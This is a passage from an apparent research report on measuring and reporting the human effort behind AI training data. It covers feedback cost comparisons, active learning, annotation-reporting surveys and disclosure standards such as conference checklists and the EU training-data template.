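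In the earlier examples, a correction takes 59 units of effort and a marking takes 9. The denominators are therefore 60 and 10, so the correction earns a higher reward only if it improves the system more than six times as much as the marking. To beat training on the system's own output, where the denominator is 1, the correction must improve the system more than 60 times as much. If effort were measured in seconds, using the times per sentence from the later user study, the correction would need 4.8 times the marking's improvement, which is only moderately lower than six.

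The table shows results on TED talks the system had not seen. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, and higher scores are better.

| Feedback | Human cost, in character edits and clicks | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting system) | 0 | 24.84 |
| Corrections only | 417,000 | 25.60 |
| Markings only | 32,000 | 25.10 |
| The system's own output only | 0 | 25.33 |
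| The regulator's choice of all three | 18,000 | 25.23 |

The regulator achieved about half the improvement of the corrections-only system with a twenty-third of the human effort. But training on the system's own output worked at least as well and required no human feedback, so the reduction in effort provides little evidence about how to combine corrections with markings. The regulator mostly chose to train on the system's own output, and it behaved much like a simple rule that picks the best-performing type of feedback three quarters of the time and another type otherwise. It doesn't seem to have learned which sentences most needed human feedback.

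The results were more favourable to human feedback on a collection of translated books, where a regulator that could choose only between corrections and markings reached 15.00 BLEU, compared with 14.87 for corrections alone and 14.73 for the system's own output. Kreutzer and Riezler suggest that full corrections were less effective for training because the books' translations were less literal.

The formula also favours quick gains, since $\Delta$ covers only the latest update. On the TED talks, corrections alone overtook the regulated systems once spending reached 80,000 to 120,000 units, so the better method depended on the size of the budget. The costs also leave out the human translations of 2,385 validation sentences, which the regulator needed to calculate its rewards. Kreutzer and Riezler present the experiment as a pilot for studies with real translators, and warn that it may have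 overestimated the cost of correcting and underestimated the cost of self-training.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

A developer can also save human time by having a model label the easy examples. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with a set of response pairs that nobody has labelled and proceed in rounds:

1. GPT-4o picks the better response in every pair, and a reward model learns from these choices.
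2. The system ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
3. People label pairs from the region of weak agreement, where GPT-4o's mistakes tend to collect. If the reward model strongly contradicts a choice, the system reverses it without asking anyone.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the pairs with strong agreement. The system then ranks all the pairs again.

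People supplied labels for 6 per cent of the pairs in a dataset of chatbot conversations and 7 per cent in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The final reward model then labelled each full dataset, and the researchers trained a language model on the labelled data. The scores measure how often a judge model preferred the trained model's outputs to those of the model before preference training.

| Source of the preference labels | Conversations | Summaries |
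|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels for all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels for all pairs, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels beat even complete human labelling, but the experiment overstates how much work they would save. The "human" labels came from public datasets that the team had already cleaned. To do this, the team trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed the 25 per cent of conversation labels and 20 per cent of summary labels with which the model disagreed. Each label that the method requested could therefore contain information from up to 161,000 human judgements. In a new project, each label would come from one person judging a difficult pair, and some labels would be wrong.

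Difficult pairs probably take longer to judge, although nobody timed the work. If they took three times as long as the average pair (an invented figure), 6 per cent of the labels would take 18 per cent of the time needed for the full set, which would still be a large saving.

How the system used the human labels mattered as much as which pairs people labelled. In a separate test on the conversations, Xu and colleagues stopped both repeating the human labels and excluding doubtful machine labels. After five rounds, the reward model's accuracy had risen only from 75.0 to 75.8 per cent, about the same as without human labels (75.7). With both steps, the same amount of human labelling raised it to 87.7 per cent.

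### Better labels or more labels

The cleaning step provides evidence about label quality. Cleaning the conversation data, which reversed a quarter of the labels, raised the win rate from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent without adding any labels. The gain on the summaries was less than one percentage point.

People can also improve quality by judging each pair more than once. Suppose a single judge is right 75 per cent of the time and a team can afford 3,000 judgements. It can label 3,000 pairs once with 75 per cent accuracy, or 1,000 pairs three times and take the majority verdict, which is right 84 per cent of the time if the judges err independently. If both responses are equally likely to be better, a label that is right with probability $p$ carries

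$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about the true answer. That is 0.19 bits for a single judgement and 0.37 for a majority verdict, or about 570 bits in total for the single judgements and 370 for the verdicts. Single labels are the better purchase on this measure, provided that new pairs are plentiful and the training method tolerates mistakes. Repetition makes more sense for an evaluation set, where each individual answer has to be right.

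Repeating judgements doesn't help much if people all make the same mistake or the labels don't measure the intended quality. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on several sets of human preferences about helpfulness. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels are inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, ended up worse than the untrained models. Comments also score higher when they are funny or more visible, and they don't read like a chatbot's answers. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not close the gap.

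Studies of data quality also have to account for price. *Dynabench* discusses ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to try to fool a model. Replacing ordinary training examples with the same number of ANLI examples improved performance, especially when the training set was small. But an ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in the two ordinary datasets. The money for 1,000 ANLI examples would have bought about 1,600 to 2,000 ordinary ones, so comparing equal numbers of examples can't show which kind is the better use of a fixed budget.

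### Human labels and synthetic stand-ins

Banerjee and colleagues mainly asked whether a fixed sum is better spent on human or synthetic preferences. They priced a human preference at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. $100 would buy 76 human preferences about helpfulness or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data caught up only on helpfulness and only at $13,000, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. In summarisation, the judge model chose Llama's summaries over the references 59 per cent of the time after $13,000 of human data, compared with 72 per cent for the best synthetic result.

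Whether human or synthetic preferences rank higher on helpfulness depends on whether the comparison fixes the number of preferences or their cost. The $13,000 bought 10,000 human preferences, and $100 would buy about as many synthetic ones. Human data did better for two of the three models when the number of preferences was equal, but synthetic data did better for all three when the cost was equal. Synthetic labels take almost no human time, regardless of how many the models produce.

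The $1.30 price comes from a project in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, so it has little to do with the datasets in the study. At $15 an hour, it pays for about five minutes of work. Each HelpSteer3 preference needed at least three annotators, who would have spent around twelve minutes in total on reading alone. At the same wage, that reading would cost $3 per preference, or $30,000 for 10,000 preferences, which would make the synthetic data look even better.

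A more serious problem is that the datasets contain different summaries as well as different labels. Banerjee and colleagues first trained each model to imitate the preferred response in every pair. The human-labelled summaries came largely from models from 2020, whereas a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Some of the synthetic data's advantage may therefore come from better text to imitate. A fairer test would have people and a model label the same pairs.

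With $13,000 split between the two sources, nearly every random mixture did worse than the better source alone. This doesn't contradict *RLTHF*, which replaced machine labels with human labels on pairs that the machine was likely to get wrong.

### Why no single substitution rate emerges

The rate that matters to a buyer is the value of the next demonstration relative to the next comparison. If $P$ is the performance of a system trained on $n_d$ demonstrations and $n_c$ comparisons, this marginal rate is

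$$s = \frac{\partial P/\partial n_d}{\partial P/\partial n_c},$$

and the next demonstration is worth buying when $s$ exceeds the cost ratio. In the book experiment, $s$ was about 1 after 5,000 demonstrations and lower after 10,000, while the cost ratio stayed at 3. The cube-stacking robots showed a similar dependence on the amount collected, with corrections ahead at 200 minutes and guided demonstrations ahead at 400.

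The first few hundred human preferences can make one starting model worse but not another, even when the human work is identical. Banerjee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could already summarise fairly well before training, with a win rate of 41 per cent. After 230 human preferences, the rate had fallen to 20 per cent, and it took about 6,000 preferences to recover. Llama 3.1 8B started near zero, so it had no such skill to lose.

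Results also depend on the task and the training method. In Raghavendra's maths experiments, demonstrations alone came fairly close to the best mixture. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), which combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning and used no human feedback, reports that demonstrations alone fell far short at predicting what proteins do. With 20,000 examples, demonstrations alone scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reinforcement learning alone scored 0.77. Using a fifth of the examples as demonstrations and the rest for reinforcement learning gave a score of 0.95.

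Even within one task, the rate can be hard to estimate because many mixtures perform almost equally well. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for every share of demonstrations $r$ that came close to the best result:

$$P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r').$$

The experiments used the four tasks from Raghavendra's study and models of up to 14 billion parameters. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 10 per cent, the acceptable shares typically covered 55 to 75 per cent of the range. The pattern was similar for DPO and for a method that generates new responses during training and rewards them.

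A tolerance of 10 per cent is generous, though. If the best mixture scores 80 per cent on a maths test, one that scores 72 still qualifies. In some cases, scores also differ little between mixtures because training had little effect. On helpfulness, one Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 at best, so the untrained model was only about 13 per cent below the best score.

Wang and colleagues also varied the price of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a preference, and the acceptable range generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. This is partly arithmetic, because at 10:1, spending between a quarter and three quarters of the money on demonstrations makes them only 3 to 23 per cent of the items, and such small shares already work well. It may also be that neither form adds much once a model has several thousand examples. In that case, $s$ is the ratio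 of two numbers close to zero, and a little noise in either can change it severalfold.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try five splits on a small model, find the range that works and use its midpoint for the large model. In their tests, this kept the large model within 5 per cent of its best score in 94 per cent of cases. The procedure reduces computing but can increase human effort. One of the five splits is all demonstrations and another is all preferences, so a team planning to buy 10,000 items would need 10,000 of each before it could choose. Trying the splits on a smaller budget would take less labelling, but Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the splits kept changing below 5,000 examples.

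## What papers report and what disclosure standards ask for

Anyone planning a labelling budget or comparing two training methods by human effort needs to know how long people took to give each kind of feedback. Researchers usually look for these times in other people's papers. Three surveys have examined how papers describe the people who label data and judge outputs, including their number, pay and training. The two broadest did not cover working time, so the share of papers that report it is unknown.

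### Three surveys of annotation reporting

Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, randomly sampled 200 of nearly 26,000 machine-learning papers published between 2013 and 2018. The papers came from medicine and the life sciences, the physical sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. At least four people read each one and answered up to 15 questions about it, such as who did the labelling and how many people judged each item. They then discussed their disagreements. Of the 200 papers, 141 trained a new classifier, and 45 of those appeared to use labels that people had made for the study.

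Of these 45 papers, 42 per cent did not report who the labellers were, and 64 per cent did not report how many there were. Labeller training was missing from 84 per cent and compensation from 69 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true share that omit compensation could be anywhere from about 55 to 80 per cent. The 14 papers that mentioned compensation did not report a wage, because the labellers were the authors in ten of them and volunteers in the other four. So none of the 45 papers reported a payment from which a reader could estimate hours.

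Two later surveys cover research on language models more closely. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers from the main venues for natural language processing (NLP) between 2018 and 2025. The papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, of which about 350 were comparisons or rankings. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. On 72 other tasks that people had also coded, it matched their agreed answers 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

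For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. They looked for 20 details that would be useful for repeating the study. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer, and none reported all 20.

| Share of papers or tasks that report | Geiger and colleagues, 2013–18 | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2018–21 | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, 2022–25 | Mei and colleagues, 2024–25 |
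|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Not asked | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| Number of people | 36% | 49% | 68% | 77% |
| Instructions | 47% | 20% | 40% | About half |
| Anything about pay | 31% | 38% | 63% | 29% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Kunilovskaya's team counted instructions as reported only if the published guidelines would let someone repeat the work, which partly explains the lower figures. The team counted pay as reported even when the work was unpaid, as it was for 15 per cent of recent tasks. Papers gave an actual amount for only 32 per cent of recent tasks, which is close to the 29 per cent that Mei's team found. Mei's team looked only at evaluations of AI outputs, which papers describe in less detail than dataset creation, according to Kunilovskaya's team.

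Authors report the number of items far more reliably than the details needed to convert it into effort. An evaluation with 170 outputs and three annotators, the medians in Mei's survey, would take less than three hours if one person judged each output and took 57 seconds, as in *PERSONAJUDGE*. It would take 60 hours if all three judged every output and took seven minutes each time, as for the long answers in the text-span study. The number of people who judged each item, which authors reported for 63 per cent of recent tasks, accounts for part of this difference, and the time per judgement accounts for the rest.

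All three surveys gave credit for partial information, so their percentages overstate how much a reader can learn. Authors reported annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks in Kunilovskaya's survey, but that includes the 40 per cent of tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. General remarks about pay also counted. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on reward models, describes its annotators' compensation as "competitive, adequate" and in line with local labour costs, but readers can't calculate hours from that description.

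A payment amount doesn't always let readers calculate the hours worked either. If a paper reports 500 comparisons at $0.50 each, the total is $250. That could pay for about 17 hours at $15 an hour, or 50 hours at $5 an hour if the workers were slower. An hourly wage without a total also isn't enough, because readers need two of the three quantities (hours, hourly pay and total pay) to calculate the third.

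The surveys also show that papers reveal little about discarded work. The share of tasks for which authors described filtering annotations or removing annotators fell from 28 per cent in 2018–21 to 24 per cent in 2022–25. In Mei's sample, 6 per cent of papers described steps to remove poor data, such as attention checks. These figures measure how often authors mentioned filtering, and a paper could mention it without reporting what share of the labels the team discarded.

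### How individual projects describe the work

Projects that collect feedback for training report human work in very different units. For five language-related projects and three robot projects from earlier sections, the table lists the figures each paper gives and the human time a reader can calculate from those figures alone.

| Project | Figures that describe the human work | Human time they imply |
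|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,207 training prompts, with four to nine outputs to rank for each | None without the minutes per ranking |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | Fewer than 500,000 fully verified pairs, at ten seconds to five minutes each | Up to 1,400 hours at the fastest speed, or 42,000 at the slowest |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) | 40,476 comparisons with three to five judges each, and typical text lengths | About 8,000 hours of reading, at 250 words a minute |
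| *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) | 4,200 judgements, with mean times for judging and explaining | 406 hours |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) | 5,797 rubrics, and the clinicians' own record of hours | 919 hours |
| *SteerUMI* (2026) | Training episodes, and collection minutes for each round | 400 minutes for 400 guided episodes |
| *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation* (2026) | 32,518 demonstrations lasting 532 hours, and rounds of corrections | 532 hours plus resets; corrections need the hours per round |
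| *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) | Episodes of demonstration and correction | None without the minutes per episode |

Several of these eight papers set out to measure effort, so a random sample would probably contain fewer time figures. In the table, the projects with usable totals either studied how people work, as *PERSONAJUDGE* did, or had people keep a record, as the clinicians did. The large preference datasets have precise item counts, but the hours spent on them are uncertain by a factor of up to 30.

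Robot projects can report the length of their recordings without extra work because the software timestamps every frame, but this leaves out the time spent on resets. Labelling websites also record when a person opens and submits each task, so language projects could often report times with just as little work. Reporting the median time per comparison would help a lot. At ten seconds to five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons could take from 280 to 8,300 hours, but if the median were 40 seconds, readers would know that at least half took 40 seconds or less.

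### What checklists, indices and the EU template cover

Conferences, researchers and governments have tried to get authors and companies to disclose more about their data. Their disclosure standards serve different purposes, mostly fairness to workers, reproducibility, copyright and safety.

| Instrument | What it covers on human work | Hours for each form of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets (2018) | Who collected the data, how they were paid and over what period | No, only the calendar period |
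| NeurIPS checklist (2021) | Instructions, hourly wage and total spending on participants | No, but a reader can calculate the total |
| ACL Responsible NLP Checklist (2022) | Instructions, recruitment and pay | No |
| List by Casper and colleagues (2023) | Types of feedback, how evaluators were chosen and trained, quality checks | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) | Largest sources of new human data, instructions, pay, location and protections | Not in the short definitions |
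| EU template for training-data summaries (2025) | Types and sources of training content | Not among its stated aims, though providers can add information |

A datasheet is a structured description of a dataset that its makers publish with it. The collection period it gives is a poor measure of effort, since six months could mean one student working on Fridays or 50 people working full-time.

The first version of the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, came closest to covering hours worked. Authors who used crowdworkers or other human participants had to say whether their paper included the estimated hourly wage and the total amount spent. Dividing the total by the wage gives an estimate of hours, so a team that spent $30,000 at $15 an hour used about 2,000 hours of work. This estimate combines all forms of feedback, so it doesn't show how long a demonstration took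 relative to a comparison. It also leaves out unpaid labelling by authors, and a platform's fees can inflate it. Later versions of the checklist have a more general question about instructions and compensation.

NeurIPS asks for more detail about computing. Authors should state how much each experiment needed, and whether the whole project used more than the paper reports, for example in failed runs. The equivalent for human effort would be to report the hours spent on each dataset, plus those spent on pilots and rejected labels.

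Casper and colleagues designed their list to help outsiders judge the risks of a system trained with RLHF. They want developers to describe how they selected evaluators because a careless or malicious evaluator could damage the system. The list includes the type of feedback but not the number of items or the time people spent. The time spent could also be relevant to risk. If a company reports that people checked 100,000 dangerous outputs, it matters whether they spent ten seconds or ten minutes on each.

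Adding a question to a checklist may not change reporting much by itself. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting jumped after ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, introduced its checklist in 2022. They scored each task by the share of relevant details that authors had reported. Scores were already rising before 2022, rose slightly that year, and then rose more slowly than before. The slowdown appeared both in tasks that created datasets and in tasks that evaluated models, so the growing number of poorly documented evaluations cannot fully explain it.

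The checklist may still have helped. ACL based it on one that NeurIPS had introduced a year earlier, so some authors may have changed their habits before 2022. Differences between ACL's own conferences also narrowed afterwards. But Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete checklists without outside validation and that reviewers rarely check the answers. A new question about hours would have the same weakness, so a conference that wants hours reported would do better to require the number in the paper than to rely on a checklist answer.

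Checking whether papers report hours need not be expensive. Kunilovskaya's team spent about €6,300 on coding 41 papers by hand, €154 per paper. Running a language model on nearly 2,000 candidate papers cost €8,300, about €4 each. A conference could use such a model to flag missing entries, though the model could not verify the hours reported.

### Companies and the EU

Commercial developers often train the most widely used models without submitting a conference paper. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Three of the indicators cover whether a company names its five largest sources of new human-generated data, gives the instructions for producing it, and explains how the workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have. An earlier edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency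 Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), included whether developers disclosed the wages they paid for data labour.

The short definitions of the 2025 indicators include the duration of the final training run and the energy and water it used, but not the hours people worked. They also rank sources "by volume", which can be a poor guide to labour, as *DeepResearch Bench II* and *ResearchRubrics* showed.

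Companies are disclosing less overall. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Some models are released without a technical report, where readers would look for labour figures. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released none for Llama 4.

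The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Wan's team expected penalties for breaking the Act's rules on such models to start in August 2026.

The template mainly serves people whose work or data may be in the training set. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it should help rights holders learn what types of content a developer used, which large public datasets it drew on and whether it respected copyright. A completed template can show a rights holder that a developer used a certain collection of articles, but reporting how long annotators spent comparing summaries of those articles would serve a different purpose. Every section has room for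 voluntary additions, so a developer could report labour there without a change in the law.

### A minimal record

The existing instruments cover who did the work and how they were paid better than how long it took. A short record could add what is missing. It would have one column for each form of feedback and these entries:

1. The number of items the project collected, and the number it used for training.
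2. The number it used for tuning and for final evaluation, listed separately.
3. The mean and median active minutes per item, the range of the middle half, and the rule for leaving out idle time.
4. Fixed hours, including writing instructions, trials, training and the researchers' own labelling.
5. Review hours.
6. Hours and pay for each skill level.
7. Any work that a model did before or during the task, such as drafting a rubric or highlighting likely errors.

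Readers need the mean to calculate the total, and the median to see how long a typical item takes. The entry on AI assistance matters because correcting a model's draft can take far less time than writing from scratch, so two projects might both report "demonstrations" that took very different amounts of work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers also give the model, version and prompts used for any machine annotation.

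WebGPT, which took roughly 5,140 hours of labelling, is a good test because Nakano and colleagues described their data collection in unusual detail. In the table, a dash means that the project's item counts, average times and procedure, as described so far, are not enough to determine the entry.

| Entry | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 6,209 | 21,548 |
| Items used for training | About 5,960 | About 16,000 |
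| Items used for tuning or evaluation | About 250 | About 5,500, with no clean split between the two |
| Mean minutes per item | 15 | 10 |
| Median and middle half | — | — |
| Rule for idle time | — | — |
| Fixed hours | Paid trials of a few hours each; total — | About 100 shared comparisons, first by the researchers; total — |
| Review hours | — | — |
| Skill level and pay | Contractors paid by the hour; rate — | Contractors paid by the hour; rate — |
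| AI assistance | — | A model wrote both answers; other help — |

The first four rows are enough to calculate marginal time. They also show that the roughly 250 validation demonstrations took about 62 hours, far less than the 920 hours for the comparisons that the team set aside for evaluation.

Fixed hours could change the total noticeably. Suppose that each new contractor spent three hours on a trial and 17 on the shared comparisons, and that the 5,140 hours include neither. Ten contractors would add 200 hours, or 4 per cent, and 50 would add 1,000 hours, or 19 per cent. The three hours and the numbers of contractors are invented. The effect on the cost ratio depends on how the team divides these hours between demonstrations and comparisons, so a record should also state the rule for dividing them.

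Papers should also report labeling times for evaluation separately. To compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, the researchers hired new contractors, gave them much shorter instructions and removed the references from the model's answers. With no references to check, each comparison probably took less than the training average of 10 minutes, so applying that average would overstate the effort.

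A record should give the total hours for everyone involved, because even careful authors can leave the total unclear. Kunilovskaya's team is one of the few to report the time spent on its own labels. It reports that two professors contributed approximately 10 hours in total, while the two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall". If "each" means each person, the team worked for about 510 hours. If it means each of the three groups, the total is about 160. The estimated cost of €6,300 suggests the lower total, which gives a rate of about €39 an hour. The higher total gives about €12, which is implausibly low for academic staff in Germany and Austria.

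Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph to show that authors can describe an annotation study briefly. It describes the five annotators and their multi-week training but gives no hours. It also reports 73 per cent agreement on yes-or-no questions, while the paper's methods section reports 81 per cent. Authors could avoid such discrepancies by calculating the reported figures from the project's log.

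### Timing people without watching everyone

Timers can count idle time as work or leave out time spent thinking. Publishing the rule for excluding idle time lets readers see whether two projects measured the same thing, though it doesn't correct these errors. Authors can also report totals under two rules, such as idle cut-offs of 30 seconds and five minutes. If a demonstration takes three times as long as a comparison under both rules, uncertainty about idle time has little effect on that ratio.

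A more serious objection is that detailed timing is a form of surveillance. An employer who logs every pause can use the log to cut pay or dismiss slow workers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues raise a related concern about demographic details, warning that reporting standards should not push authors to collect sensitive data without good reason.

A project can avoid most of this by timing only a random sample of items, with the workers' knowledge, and deleting the names. The sample doesn't have to be large. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the item times divided by their mean, the average from $n$ independent timings has a 95 per cent margin of error of about

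$$\pm\frac{1.96\,c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

as a share of the mean. With $c = 1$, meaning that the times vary a great deal, 100 timings give the mean to within 20 per cent and 400 give it to within 10 per cent. Timing 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons would easily distinguish a ratio of five from a ratio of two. It would be less helpful for smaller differences, since a true ratio of 1.5 could appear as anything from about 1.1 to 2.

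For this formula to hold, the timings have to come from many people. A hundred timings from one fast worker are a poor guide to how fast the rest of the team works. Small teams also make anonymity difficult. The median evaluation in Mei's survey had three annotators. If two were students and one was a physician, an entry for "physicians" would reveal one person's speed and pay. Such a project should combine the groups or publish only the total hours, even though readers then lose some detail about skill.

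Documentation also takes time. Mei's team accepts that researchers who change their models quickly may put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but argues that they should state this trade-off openly. Most of the extra work for the record above is setting up the log. Logging hours during a project takes less time than reconstructing them afterwards and gives better figures.

### Incentives to understate or withhold hours

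If readers start to favour methods that need little human time, authors will have a reason to report less of it. They could do this without making up numbers, by choosing a short idle cut-off, treating the researchers' own labelling as engineering, or leaving out annotators whose work they rejected. When comparing two methods, they could also count preparation time for the rival method but not for their own.

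Reporting pay as well as hours makes this harder. Suppose a paper lists 500 hours at $20 an hour but total spending of $18,000. The hours account for $10,000, so a reader can ask where the other $8,000 went. It may have paid for platform fees or bonuses, or for 400 hours of discarded work. The check fails when authors or salaried staff do the labelling, because their work doesn't appear on a separate invoice. When a paper compares two methods, the best protection is to apply the same rules to both and publish the anonymous timings.

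Publishing annotation times also poses a risk to workers. A published median of four minutes can become next year's target, and annotators who have to meet it may stop reading carefully. Publishing the range alongside the median shows that slower work is normal, but a client can still misuse the figures. Papers should therefore report agreement between annotators, or accuracy on items with known answers, next to the times.

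Companies have a different reason to withhold hours. Publishing the number of items for each form of feedback would disclose part of a training recipe, and adding hours and wages would disclose what it cost. In Wan's sample, the five largest AI companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored well below the others on disclosing information about how they build their models. Lambert notes that outsiders therefore can't check how a company's published account of its model's intended behavior relates to the instructions annotators received.

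Secrecy is avoidable, though. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the same index, including points for six indicators on which no other company disclosed enough. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for this information because they take on some of the model's risks. Customers could also ask about human review, such as how many hours physicians spent checking a medical model.

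A company that will not publish exact figures could give a range or show the full record to an outside auditor. Casper and colleagues recommend private disclosure to auditors when public details might help others build dangerous systems. A range such as 1,000 to 10,000 hours would give the public a rough idea of how much human work went into a model, but it would be too wide to show which of two training methods needs less labour, because the difference is often only twofold. Researchers who publish a claim about efficiency should therefore give the actual hours.

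The last objection is that a figure such as 5,140 hours looks more exact and more comparable than it is. The WebGPT total comes from two rounded averages, so "about 5,000 hours" describes it better. Comparing totals across tasks is riskier still, because an hour spent choosing between paintings and an hour spent checking code for AI agents require different skills and may teach a model very different amounts. The record is best used to compare methods within one project, or to plan a similar project with similar workers. It would be a mistake for a conference or an index to turn the entries into a single score, because a project could then improve its ranking by replacing ten hours of a physician's time with nine hours from someone without medical training.

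## Cases in which counting human effort changed a result

Researchers in several older branches of machine learning have revisited published comparisons and counted a resource that the originals left out, such as annotators' time or the labels used for tuning. The fuller count reversed some conclusions, weakened others and left a few intact. Most of these cases involve small models that label words, sentences or images, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the accounting problems are the same.

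### Informative items that take longer

In active learning, the model chooses which items people label next. Under a common rule, uncertainty selection, it picks the items on which its own predictions are least confident. Papers usually report the saving in labels. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that most of this research assumes that every item costs the same, although active learning tends to pick difficult and ambiguous ones. If it needs a share $s$ fewer labels and each takes $h$ times as long, it saves time only when

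$$h < \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

A 40 per cent saving in labels therefore disappears if the chosen items take 1.67 times as long.

In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) studied active learning with texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, whose morphemes (word parts) linguists label by grammatical function. They first ran a simulation that reused existing labels. Uncertainty selection reduced errors by 7.9 per cent compared with random selection when they measured effort in clauses, but by 4.6 per cent when they measured it in morphemes. Uncertainty selection had chosen longer clauses, so about two fifths of its apparent advantage came from counting effort in clauses.

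Two linguists, one who had worked extensively on Uspanteko and one who was new to it, then labelled clauses while the researchers timed each one. When effort was counted in morphemes, the newcomer's best results, which came from random clauses with labels suggested by the model, seemed to beat the expert's, which came from uncertainty selection. Counting time instead reversed the ranking, with the expert clearly ahead and the newcomer needing about 35 hours to catch up. Both still worked far more efficiently with a model's help than by the usual practice of labelling clauses in order without it. Because the study had only one person at each level of experience, it can't separate expertise from other personal differences.

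Baldridge and Palmer also discuss earlier work by Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), who found that the effort needed to label an item varies with both the item and the annotator. Accounting for this effort could improve active learning, but it was still difficult to predict.

Active learning can still save a lot of effort when effort is counted in hours. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) used a user study to estimate how long each sentence would take to label. By these estimates, active learning needed 77 per cent fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5 per cent accuracy at tagging parts of speech. The saving would disappear only if the estimates understated the time for the selected sentences, relative to the random ones, by a factor of more than four. The best selection method still depended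 on how the researchers measured effort.

Reported labelling time may also exclude time spent waiting. Ngai and Yarowsky (2000), in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, had seven computer science students label sentences in batches of 50. The students waited about three minutes while a server chose each new batch, a wait the paper calls a rest break. If labelling a batch took 25 minutes (an invented figure), paying people for the breaks would add 12 per cent to the cost. Faster computers don't always remove the wait, because some newer methods do far more calculation. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reports high computing times for a method that evaluates every pairing of item and annotator.

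### Labels that went into tuning

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho re-examined the few-shot method ADAPET in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). ADAPET was then the best such method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. It trained on 32 labelled examples per task, but its developers had used other labelled examples to decide when to stop training and what share of words to hide from the model. Perez and colleagues chose both settings again using only the 32 examples.

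| Method | How the two settings were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPET, as published | With extra labels | 77.3 |
| iPET, as published | Not re-examined | 76.8 |
| PET, as published | Not re-examined | 74.1 |
| ADAPET | At random | 73.9 |
| ADAPET | With the 32 examples | 73.0–73.4 |

ADAPET fell from first place in the published ranking to below both PET and iPET. Choosing settings with the 32 examples worked no better than choosing them at random. The new ranking doesn't prove that PET and iPET are better, because their scores come from the original papers. Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed such elaborate methods without looking at validation labels.

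The unreported labels could represent far more work than the reported ones. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings takes several thousand examples. At 30 seconds per label (an invented figure), 32 labels take 16 minutes and 3,000 take 25 hours.

Labelled data used to choose prompts can also go uncounted. In a test of factual knowledge, prompts chosen with five examples scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompts, which earlier work had found using many more labels. Perez and colleagues also point to CLIP, an image-recognition model that achieved high accuracy on ImageNet "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task's labels. Its published code showed that the developers had tuned their prompts and category names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone raised accuracy by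 5 per cent.

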